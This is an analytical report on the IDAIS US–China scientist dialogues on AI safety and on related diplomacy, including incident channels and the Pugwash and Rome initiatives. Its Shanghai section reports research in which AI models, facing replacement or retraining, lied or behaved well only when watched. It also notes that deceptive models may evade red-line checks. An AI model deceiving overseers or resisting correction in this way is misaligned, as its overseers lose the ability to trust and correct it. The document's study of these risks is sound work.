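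Pugwash participants dealt with a similar problem in much more detail. In 1962, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck on underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on distant instruments. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared they would spy. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on the territory of the nuclear powers. The host country would look after a station but could not open it without leaving a trace. An international commission would collect the records at intervals, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors to visit.

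A diplomat could tell from this proposal what the device would measure, where it would stand, who would maintain it and who would read the results. The Venice statement lists promising areas to investigate but gives none of these details for AI chips.

The comparison is a little unfair, because seismologists had studied ground waves for decades by 1962, and a nuclear explosion produces a physical signal. No instrument can detect whether an AI model is deceptive. The closest parallel to a black box is a tamper-proof chip, installed on a rival's territory, that counts computing operations. It could help check whether a country had declared its large training runs, but it could not show whether the resulting model was safe.

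The format of the meetings also mattered. The black-box idea came from a small group of specialists working on one technical problem, whereas the Venice text had to cover all of AI safety and be acceptable to everyone who signed it.

### Shanghai 2025: a danger in the present tense

The Shanghai signatories said that some current AI systems have shown "the capability and propensity" to work against their developers' safety measures and controls. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, presents this as the statement's main point. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse signed the statement, notes that earlier IDAIS statements described such risks as largely in the future.

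"Propensity" is a stronger word than "capability" because it means that a model sometimes deceives without being asked, not just that it can deceive when asked. The signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies. Most of the research available at the time came from staged tests, in which researchers gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers meant to replace or retrain it. The model sometimes lied, or behaved well only while it seemed to be under observation.

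Such tests are good evidence that some systems behave this way, which is all the signatories claimed in that sentence, but poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke it. The signatories were more cautious about where this might lead, writing of growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control".

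Their first request, for safety assurance from developers, is a shorter version of the Venice framework. It includes evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

The second request, for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", addresses the main weakness of the Beijing list. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. The new lines also prohibit actions, whereas three of the five Beijing lines limited a system's capabilities. Both sides can examine evidence of an action, but only after it has happened. This change suits a statement about deception poorly, because a deceptive model may avoid forbidden actions while it believes someone is watching.

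The third request is for research on systems that are "safe by design". Developers usually train a powerful model first, then train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters. If these safeguards fail, the model still has its dangerous abilities. A system that is safe by design would have limits built in from the start. The signatories treated this as a subject for research investment, which was realistic because nobody knew how to build a leading general-purpose model this way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner of the meeting, has a modest project along these lines that uses mathematical proof to check code written by AI agents, though such proofs can't guarantee anything about the model that wrote the code.

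### London 2026: attackers with few resources

The London meeting opened on 17 April 2026, amid concern about AI's effect on computer security. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). On 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in a letter that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. They wrote that the most serious attacks had until then relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals (*AI cyber threats*, 2026).

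The scientists in London similarly argued that AI lowers "the floor for who can cause harm" and raises the ceiling on how much harm is possible, according to the text Tsinghua AIR published. They wrote that leading systems can do in hours what takes expert teams weeks, and can find weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.

The main policy request on cyberattacks is staggered release. Governments and developers would agree on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would be tested and, if necessary, delayed. During the delay, vetted defenders would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The developer would then give more people access, with identity checks for the most capable models and monitoring for misuse. The signatories want a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to secure these arrangements.

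Staggered release suits computer security because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed. Defenders keep their head start only until another developer releases a comparable model without waiting, so the leading AI countries would all need to take part. A delay matters even more for open-weight models because the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

Other requests are addressed mainly to governments. The signatories want them to protect critical infrastructure, replace outdated software, learn to evaluate models themselves and share information about threats across borders. They call this sharing "essential" among the leading AI countries. It may be the hardest request to carry out, because an undisclosed software flaw is also useful to an intelligence service.

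In biology, the signatories expect the same trend on a slower timeline. Because a software update can't fix human vulnerability to disease, they rely more on restricting access and preparing society. They want developers to reserve the most dangerous capabilities and datasets for vetted users. Authorities would get early access to models that might help in biological attacks, under graded rules like those for high-security laboratories. Governments would require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and invest in detecting and responding to outbreaks.

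### The forecast after eight months

The London signatories predicted that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". That year ends in April 2027, and not quite eight months of it had passed by early December 2026.

The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made a similar prediction in June, in a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026).

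But the wording makes it hard to score. "Certain" capabilities could mean almost any. "Minimal capacity" is also ambiguous, because Tsinghua University explains it in English as minimal technical capacity, while the official Chinese translation refers to extremely limited resources. A rich gang without expertise would fit the first description but not the second. Another passage in the statement even seems to imply that the change has already happened, since it says that attacks that once required well-resourced actors "can be performed by far more people".

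Confirming the forecast would require evidence that weaker attackers are doing more than before. AI-assisted attacks alone would not be enough, because they predate the forecast. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were already using general-purpose AI.

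Several cases from late 2026 point in that direction.

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- India's cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attackers were triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports.
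- Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider. The intruders reached subscriber records and planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).
- In December the FBI warned of autonomous AI tools in attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports the bureau's view of the trend. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) adds that the campaigns date from at least October and that people still direct the tools, which automate the steps from reconnaissance to data theft.

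The signatories were right that some damage was likely, but it is not yet clear whether their forecast about capabilities was correct. The harm described in these cases consists of breaches, stolen data and fraudulent payments, while the statement's examples of sophisticated attacks are closed hospitals and power cuts. It is also unclear how skilled the attackers were. They may have been experienced gangs using AI to work faster, which is a serious problem but not the one the signatories predicted.

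Sabin (2026) reports in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* that state-backed hackers are also gaining speed and scale from AI, so the standard of comparison is rising. A criminal who could match a state's 2024 abilities might still be far behind states in 2026.

By April 2027 the forecast will probably have come true in a weak sense, with unskilled people carrying out some attacks that used to need a professional team. Confirming more than that would require better shared evidence about who uses AI in attacks and how. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes gaps in this evidence.

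### Two readings of the London turn

The table shows how the requests changed. The Shanghai column is based on summaries by the organisers and Concordia AI, which may leave out smaller points.

| Request | Ditchley 2023 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | Yes | Kept | Not listed | Dropped |
| Red lines | To be defined | Beijing list kept, early-warning thresholds added | Kept, now "verifiable" and about actions | Dropped, but thresholds kept for cyber capabilities |
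| Proof of safety from developers | Before release and during training | Safety case above a threshold | Kept as "safety assurance" | Dropped, but testing before release kept |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Kept, with possible expert approval | International body for verification | Evaluation capacity in each leading AI country |
| Monitoring after release | Incident tracking | Automatic checks added | Kept | Narrowed to misuse |
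| International institutions | "Coordination process" | Body of national safety authorities | Body for standards and verification | Information sharing |
| Safety research | A third of AI research budgets | Global funds | Research on safe design | Public funding for safeguards, no figure |
| Limits on who may use a model | No | No | Not listed | Added |
| Defences outside AI companies | No | Emergency plans | Not listed | Infrastructure, screening and health defences added |

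On a favourable reading, the signatories had found a threat that both governments share. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything if a criminal can shut down a power grid, and they can agree on that without accepting limits on their own companies' research. Both sides showed signs of official interest. The American agencies joined the June warning, and in 2025 Yu Xiaohui, the head of the Chinese research institute CAICT, publicly warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear technology. IDAIS had already warned in its Ditchley statement that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

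The common ground is smaller than it looks, however, because it excludes the hackers who work for each state. The two governments may also have had more to discuss about loss of control than the signatories assumed. Xi Jinping publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, three months after the London meeting. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, one contributor calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it.

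A less favourable reading is that IDAIS had moved away from limits on developers. The London statement omits registration, safety cases and red lines, and it mentions loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should be a warning. Many of the new requests call for action by others, such as hospitals, electricity companies and public health authorities.

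This criticism is partly wrong. A legally binding delay is a real burden on a company that wants to sell its newest model, and the Venice signatories had not insisted on expert approval. But at Ditchley and in Venice the signatories wanted some control over what developers train, while in London they asked mainly for limits on who may use the resulting models, and when. Such limits are a sensible way to deal with criminals, who need access to a model before they can misuse it, but they do little about a system that is dangerous in its developer's own hands. A company could meet nearly all the London requests and still train a model that improves itself, and use it in-house, without asking anyone's permission.

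## How the AI scientists reach governments

The London signatories addressed their requests to states, "the US and China in particular". The IDAIS organisers have also tried to bring scientists and officials together in person. They have done so at least twice in China, but there is no record of a comparable meeting in Washington.

### Presentations in Beijing, Shanghai and Venice

In March 2024 the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing the day after agreeing on them. In Shanghai in July 2025 they presented their statement on deception to senior officials and company executives. The only listener the organisers identify is Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, whom *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists among the chief executives in Beijing. Because the organisers do not name any of the officials, outsiders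 cannot tell which ministries heard the proposals or how much authority the listeners had. It is therefore hard to tell whether the enthusiasm the organisers report from Beijing was real interest or politeness towards famous guests.

On 24 July 2025, the third day of the Shanghai dialogue, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Concordia AI adds that Yao also attended, and that Chen is one of the Politburo's 24 members, which places him among China's most powerful officials. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened the day after the dialogue ended.

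It is unclear whether either official saw the consensus statement, although two signatories met a Politburo member in the same week that they signed it. The city government described Chen's guests as WAIC attendees and did not mention IDAIS. The guests included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, neither of whom signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the risks he stressed in his public speeches, such as loss of control, but the official accounts do not specify which risks came up.

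The policymakers in Venice had less power. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes them as policy experts, "including former heads of state". The organisers name only Mary Robinson, who left the Irish presidency in 1997. As a former president, she could contact serving ministers but had no authority over their ministries.

Some participants also reach governments through official scientific bodies. After the Bletchley summit, the British government chose Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi helped oversee its 2025 edition. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and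 colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Through IDAIS, Bengio can say what he thinks governments should do, but to a much smaller audience.

The organisers' staff use such channels too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Saad Siddiqui, a policy researcher at SAIF, alongside staff of Singapore's digital ministry and the head of South Korea's AI safety institute.

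### No equivalent in Washington

No public record shows an IDAIS group presenting a statement to the American government or Congress. Individual signatories may have briefed officials privately, but the organisers report no such meetings. IDAIS has never met in the United States.

The nearest documented event was a panel on existential risk from AI, held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, ten days after the London meeting ended. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, chaired it. Three of the four speakers, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had signed IDAIS statements but did not speak for IDAIS. The fourth was David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal. The two Chinese scientists, Xue and Zeng, took part online. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestreamed discussion of about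 75 minutes.

Xue called for "safe zones" in which the US and China could cooperate while remaining rivals elsewhere. Researchers in these zones would jointly develop safety technology and monitor risks, and would recognise each other's standards, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) notes that Sanders was breaking with both parties, which treat AI as a race against China.

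Unlike the presentations in China, this event was public, and its host, Sanders, did not belong to the governing party. He also had no special access to the White House. He told the audience that he was "surprised and delighted" to see AI safety on the agenda for the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Critics also attacked the event before it began. Fox News (2026) quotes Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, as saying that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns but objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries". According to the news aggregator Particle News, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee called Sanders a threat to national security, and the treasury secretary, Scott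 Bessent, criticised the decision to ask foreigners about American AI rules.

Two weeks later Bessent praised an agreement to hold AI talks with Beijing. If the aggregator's summary is right, he objected to who was talking to the Chinese experts, not to the subject. That may help explain why there was no presentation in Washington. An American official who meets the group risks hostile press coverage, while a Chinese official gets good publicity from meeting a Nobel laureate.

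### Advisers on one side, outsiders on the other

Chinese participants need a special presentation less, because several of them already advise the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China. Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms included keeping AI under human control. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise.

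These three and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, are the four people Singer and colleagues profile as builders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, a role for which several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for months before it emerged. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event alongside the Paris AI summit where CnAISDA debuted in February 2025. The Qi Zhi Institute was also a partner for the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai five months later.

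CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. As of June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

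CnAISDA's exact relationship with the state is uncertain. Fu wrote that it had government support, and in July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, became the first to confirm this in public. He was speaking at WAIC's main session on safety, which CnAISDA hosted the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Concordia AI lists Yao, Xue, Hinton and Bengio among the speakers. Yao and Xue, who had attended the dialogue as private individuals, were now speaking at an event hosted by a body that represents China.

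The American participants have no comparable position. They are mostly professors, company staff and people from non-profits, and those who know government well are usually former officials. Changes of administration further weaken their contacts with government. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA debuted, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

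Everyone at IDAIS formally speaks as an individual, but this means something different for the Chinese and Western participants. If Fu Ying proposes an international inspectorate, people will reasonably assume that she has some idea of what Beijing would accept, whereas nobody would suppose that the White House was behind the same proposal from Russell.

This does not make the Chinese participants mouthpieces for their government. At WAIC in 2024, Yao told the audience that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". No Chinese leader has spoken like that in public. Fu's independence is harder to judge. In an article about the launch of CnAISDA, she defended open-source models and challenged Bengio, with whom she had already signed two IDAIS statements. Her view suits Chinese industry, which is strong in open-source models, but many Western researchers also hold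 it.

The signature lists make these ties hard to see. The organisers' page, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, gives only Tsinghua posts for Xue and no post for Fu. It gives Zeng's role at the United Nations but not his seat on the Chinese committee. The page also leaves out the careers of some Western signatories, so the omissions are probably careless rather than deliberate. A reader in Washington who finds the missing posts elsewhere may still suspect that they were hidden.

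Soviet scientists at Pugwash were under much tighter control. The party gave them written directives, and there was a KGB man among them. Nobody has documented anything similar at IDAIS, but historians learned of the Soviet directives from archives decades later, so the lack of documentation is so far only weak evidence that the Chinese participants are free of such control.

The Chinese scientists took more of the initiative than the Soviet scientists of 1957, who joined a project that Westerners had started. Yao co-founded IDAIS, and he and his colleagues spent years arguing for a Chinese safety body.

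The American side has changed in the opposite direction. Early American Pugwashites were outsiders too, but within about five years advisers such as Jerome Wiesner were attending. IDAIS has reached its third anniversary without a comparable American participant. American officials can therefore learn from its statements roughly what people close to Beijing will sign, but Chinese officials learn very little from them about Washington.

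### What the two governments discussed themselves

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In Singer's view, the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

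Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* judges the Geneva talks more favourably and credits them with the November 2024 agreement, in which the US and Chinese governments affirmed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Both judgements can be right. The agreement was the first of its kind, but it was easy to make because neither government wanted to let software start a nuclear war. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about other military uses of AI. No such talks followed, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

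After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the dialogue aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, the threat the London signatories had chosen a month earlier. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

The two governments took about four months to set up their AI dialogue. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the dialogue was now established. Bessent also proposed a system for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). According to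 Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of wider consultations on trade.

Xi came to Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*).

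In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

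According to EconoTimes, Bessent expected that month's talks with China to address the safety of advanced AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

### What scientists can add once governments talk

The incident channel is an example of an official plan that needs technical work, because somebody has to define an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, and it is not obvious whether Washington should have alerted Beijing on the first day, once the full extent was clear, or not at all. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, who wants named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Scientists from both countries could draft the classification and test it on the known cases of 2026. If they could not agree on how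 to classify the Hugging Face attack, officials would be unlikely to agree on how to classify a new incident during a crisis.

A second technical problem is telling an accident from an attack. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate strike. She suggests joint exercises based on imagined incidents, which researchers can run without forcing their governments to take a position.

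In July 2025, fourteen months before Bessent proposed the channel, several institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The IDAIS signatories Robert Trager, Xue Lan and Fu Ying led three of the host institutes. Separately, at conferences in Shanghai and Beijing, Americans outside government presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control over AI. They adapted it from the way intelligence agencies watch for threats, and also discussed their ideas privately with officials and researchers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

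Scientists who lay the groundwork for a channel between governments cannot make governments use it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Professors also cannot replace companies, which will usually be the first to know that one of their models has caused serious harm. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the lack of private-sector involvement an important gap in the plan. IDAIS is badly placed to fill that gap because it has only one participant from a leading Western developer.

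Unofficial meetings are also useful because they can continue when official ones stop. IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London between the Geneva talks and the agreement of May 2026. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) recorded the eighth round of another unofficial series, between former officials and experts from both countries. That group discussed semiconductors, which the Venice and London statements didn't mention. Former officials are probably better at keeping political discussions going, while IDAIS adds people who can judge whether a proposed safety test would work.

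That expertise might have helped a little in Geneva, because the American experts could have discussed technical risks with Yao or Zhang if either had been on the Chinese side. But the Chinese government sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about chips, and no choice of experts would have removed the disagreement about what to discuss.

Unofficial participants can also raise ideas that would be risky for an official to mention. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes Track II as a way to explore topics that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. If an American official asked what safety measures China would offer in return for chips, Beijing would take the question as an opening bid. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such bargain. Scientists from the two countries could still work out how inspectors might verify a limit on chips, and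 their governments would be free to ignore the answer.

A testing standard drafted jointly by Chinese and American scientists could also be easier for China to accept. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, is open to exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

The Chinese participants are less free to experiment in this way than the Americans. People may take a suggestion from Fu Ying or Xue Lan as a hint from Beijing, so both have more reason to be careful than an American professor does. For the same reason, an unexpected suggestion from either of them deserves more attention.

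### Leaks and borrowed legitimacy

American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese capabilities that have military uses. Singer draws a sensible boundary for official talks. Each side can discuss how to organise red-teaming, but should not reveal its prompts for extracting sensitive data from models or the specialised biological knowledge it feeds into them. He also wants the American government to consult AI companies, which know best what needs protecting.

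The organisers' accounts of the five IDAIS meetings do not mention any such boundary or any advance review of presentations. The 2023 guide advised against most military topics but described leaks as a modest danger, since researchers can publish their insights anyway. That argument is weaker now that leading companies hold back their strongest models and some of the evidence about them.

Even so, IDAIS is probably not a serious source of leaks. In Beijing, at least, the technical sessions dealt with safety research, and most of the Western participants are academics with few company secrets to give away. The Chinese side may also not have much to learn about safety testing. Singer cites a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks resembled his own company's. Washington's main complaint about lost knowledge concerns distillation,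 which means training a model on the output of another. This requires access to the other model, not a meeting with scientists. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China rejected the accusation.

American law creates a more immediate risk for the organisers. By June 2025 the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the partner for the second meeting, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The academy's leaders had signed the statements in Beijing and Venice, but nobody from the academy signed the one in Shanghai. The organisers do not explain this, and it may be a coincidence.

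Critics have a better case when they argue that the dialogues lend China legitimacy. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs CnAISDA largely because it wants a place in international discussions, and in mid-2025 they found few signs that CnAISDA's work had led to stricter safety rules in China. When Bengio and Hinton appear beside CnAISDA's leaders, they help China look like a responsible power whether or not it regulates its own developers. The government may benefit from the Chinese scientists' reputation even if the scientists are entirely sincere.

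The objection that these dialogues give China recognition has been somewhat weaker since May 2026, because a president who sets up an AI dialogue with Xi gives China far more recognition than a few professors can. The remaining problem is disclosure. The organisers could largely solve it by printing each signatory's past and present government posts and advisory roles next to the name. This would not satisfy those who reject all contact with Chinese institutions, but it would let everyone else judge how far each person signed in a personal capacity.

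## Scientist initiatives on AI that chose other designs

IDAIS participants talk in private and sign a joint text of policy recommendations that no government asked for. Other scientists with similar worries about AI have made different choices.

| Initiative | Convener | Participants | Output | Tie to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on AI and nuclear weapons, Rome, July 2026 | Pugwash | 20 specialists, some from industry | Report without a claim of consensus | None stated |
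| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, July 2026 | The Assembly, with Pugwash as a partner | More than 200, including laureates and religious leaders | Public declaration | The Vatican as host |
| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2025 and 2026 | Government of Singapore | More than 100 in 2026, including company staff and officials | List of research priorities | A government runs it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Governments at the Bletchley summit | More than 100 experts, plus reviewers | Review of the evidence | Governments requested it and nominate a panel |
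| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Two non-profits and a university centre | More than 300 prominent people | Open letter | Launched at the United Nations |
| Letter on AI and cybersecurity, October 2026 | A group of scientists | About 400 scientists | Open letter | None |

### A workshop and a declaration in one week

Pugwash itself has approached AI through its old subject, nuclear weapons. On 13 July 2026 it held a one-day workshop in Rome with 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. It then published a summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, which it said should not be treated as a consensus statement or a formal policy position.

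Because nobody had to sign anything, Pugwash could publish arguments that complicate its own cause. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, and the specialists explained how a government could keep that promise formally but not in practice. For example, an officer might see only the radar data that a program has selected and have minutes to choose between two options. She would still give the order, but the program would have largely determined it. The specialists argued that her control is meaningful only if she understands the system, can get an independent assessment, and has the time and authority to reject the recommendation. These conditions may cancel the advantage of using AI, because checking its output can take up the time it saved.

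The specialists were also cautious about using AI to verify arms control agreements, which supporters of arms control usually welcome. AI can search satellite images, help identify nuclear tests and supplement inspectors where access is restricted. But a government that finds its rival's missiles without the rival's consent can also target them. The rival may respond by hiding the missiles or preparing to fire them sooner.

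Some of the measures suggested in Rome are specific enough for officials to work on, such as limits on silent software updates and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems, but officials cannot tell how much support each has. Pugwash writes that governance should concentrate on weapons and uses of AI and not try to regulate all AI development, but does not say how many of the specialists held that view. The summary also doesn't name the specialists, so their reputations cannot add to its credibility. An IDAIS statement leaves less room for doubt and disagreement, but it shows exactly who supports it.

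The next day, many of Pugwash's leading figures were at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, for a very different event, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. Pugwash was an organising partner of the assembly, which ran from 14 to 16 July. One of the assembly's two purposes was to create public awareness and momentum, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

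After two days of panels and working groups, the organisers presented the Rome Declaration at the city's Capitol. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) puts the number of laureates at the assembly at 30, including organisations that have won the prize. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that over a dozen laureates signed the declaration that day. According to the editor's note to the declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), a smaller assembly of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts had met in Chicago a year earlier and aimed its recommendations at policymakers.

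The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) sets out six principles, ranging from nuclear disarmament to the education of young people. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but does not define "reckless". It also calls for ensuring that an automated system never makes the final decision to launch, a standard that the hurried officer with her two options would meet. The declaration asks for "meaningful human control" but does not define it, although the specialists at the workshop had specified what it requires.

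The declaration is weaker on self-improvement than the Beijing red line, which requires human approval and assistance. The Rome signatories object to fully automated self-improvement only "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A company could let a model build its successor alone and still comply, as long as it monitored the process and kept a working off switch. The Rome rule is easier to verify, because an inspector can test an off switch, but it permits the unassisted self-improvement that the Beijing signatories wanted to prevent.

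The declaration also includes a call to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", which is hard to reconcile with the workshop's advice to leave AI development in general alone. Pugwash was involved in both events but presented neither text as its own policy, so the texts don't show what Pugwash thinks about slowing AI down. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin, of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value depends on governments turning its principles into rules.

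The signatories close with a line from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The quotation fits, because scientists in the 1950s also made their public appeal at one event and held most of their discussions at others. Pugwash separated the two in July 2026, though only by a day, so a participant could doubt the case for a slowdown at the workshop without having to sign or refuse a text about it that evening. IDAIS participants have to hold their discussions and make their public appeal at the same meeting.

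Neither event in Rome was a dialogue between the United States and China, and Pugwash's contacts with China take place at other meetings. Pugwash lists a recent meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk reduction and disruptive technologies. In September 2025 its secretary general, the physicist Karen Hallberg, also met Peng Qinghua, president of the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament (Pugwash, *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US*, 2025). Peng is a vice chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature, so the unofficial contact on the communist side has high official rank, as in Soviet times. The two discussed possible collaboration and keeping channels for dialogue open.

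Pugwash has also become more public than it was in the Cold War. The programme for its Hiroshima conference lists the plenary on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons as open, and the secretary general's report and the banquet as closed (Pugwash, 2025).

### What government backing costs

Singapore's government organised the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and again on 18–19 May 2026. Each meeting produced a document called the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 edition, published by Singapore AISI, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority shared secretariat work with two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

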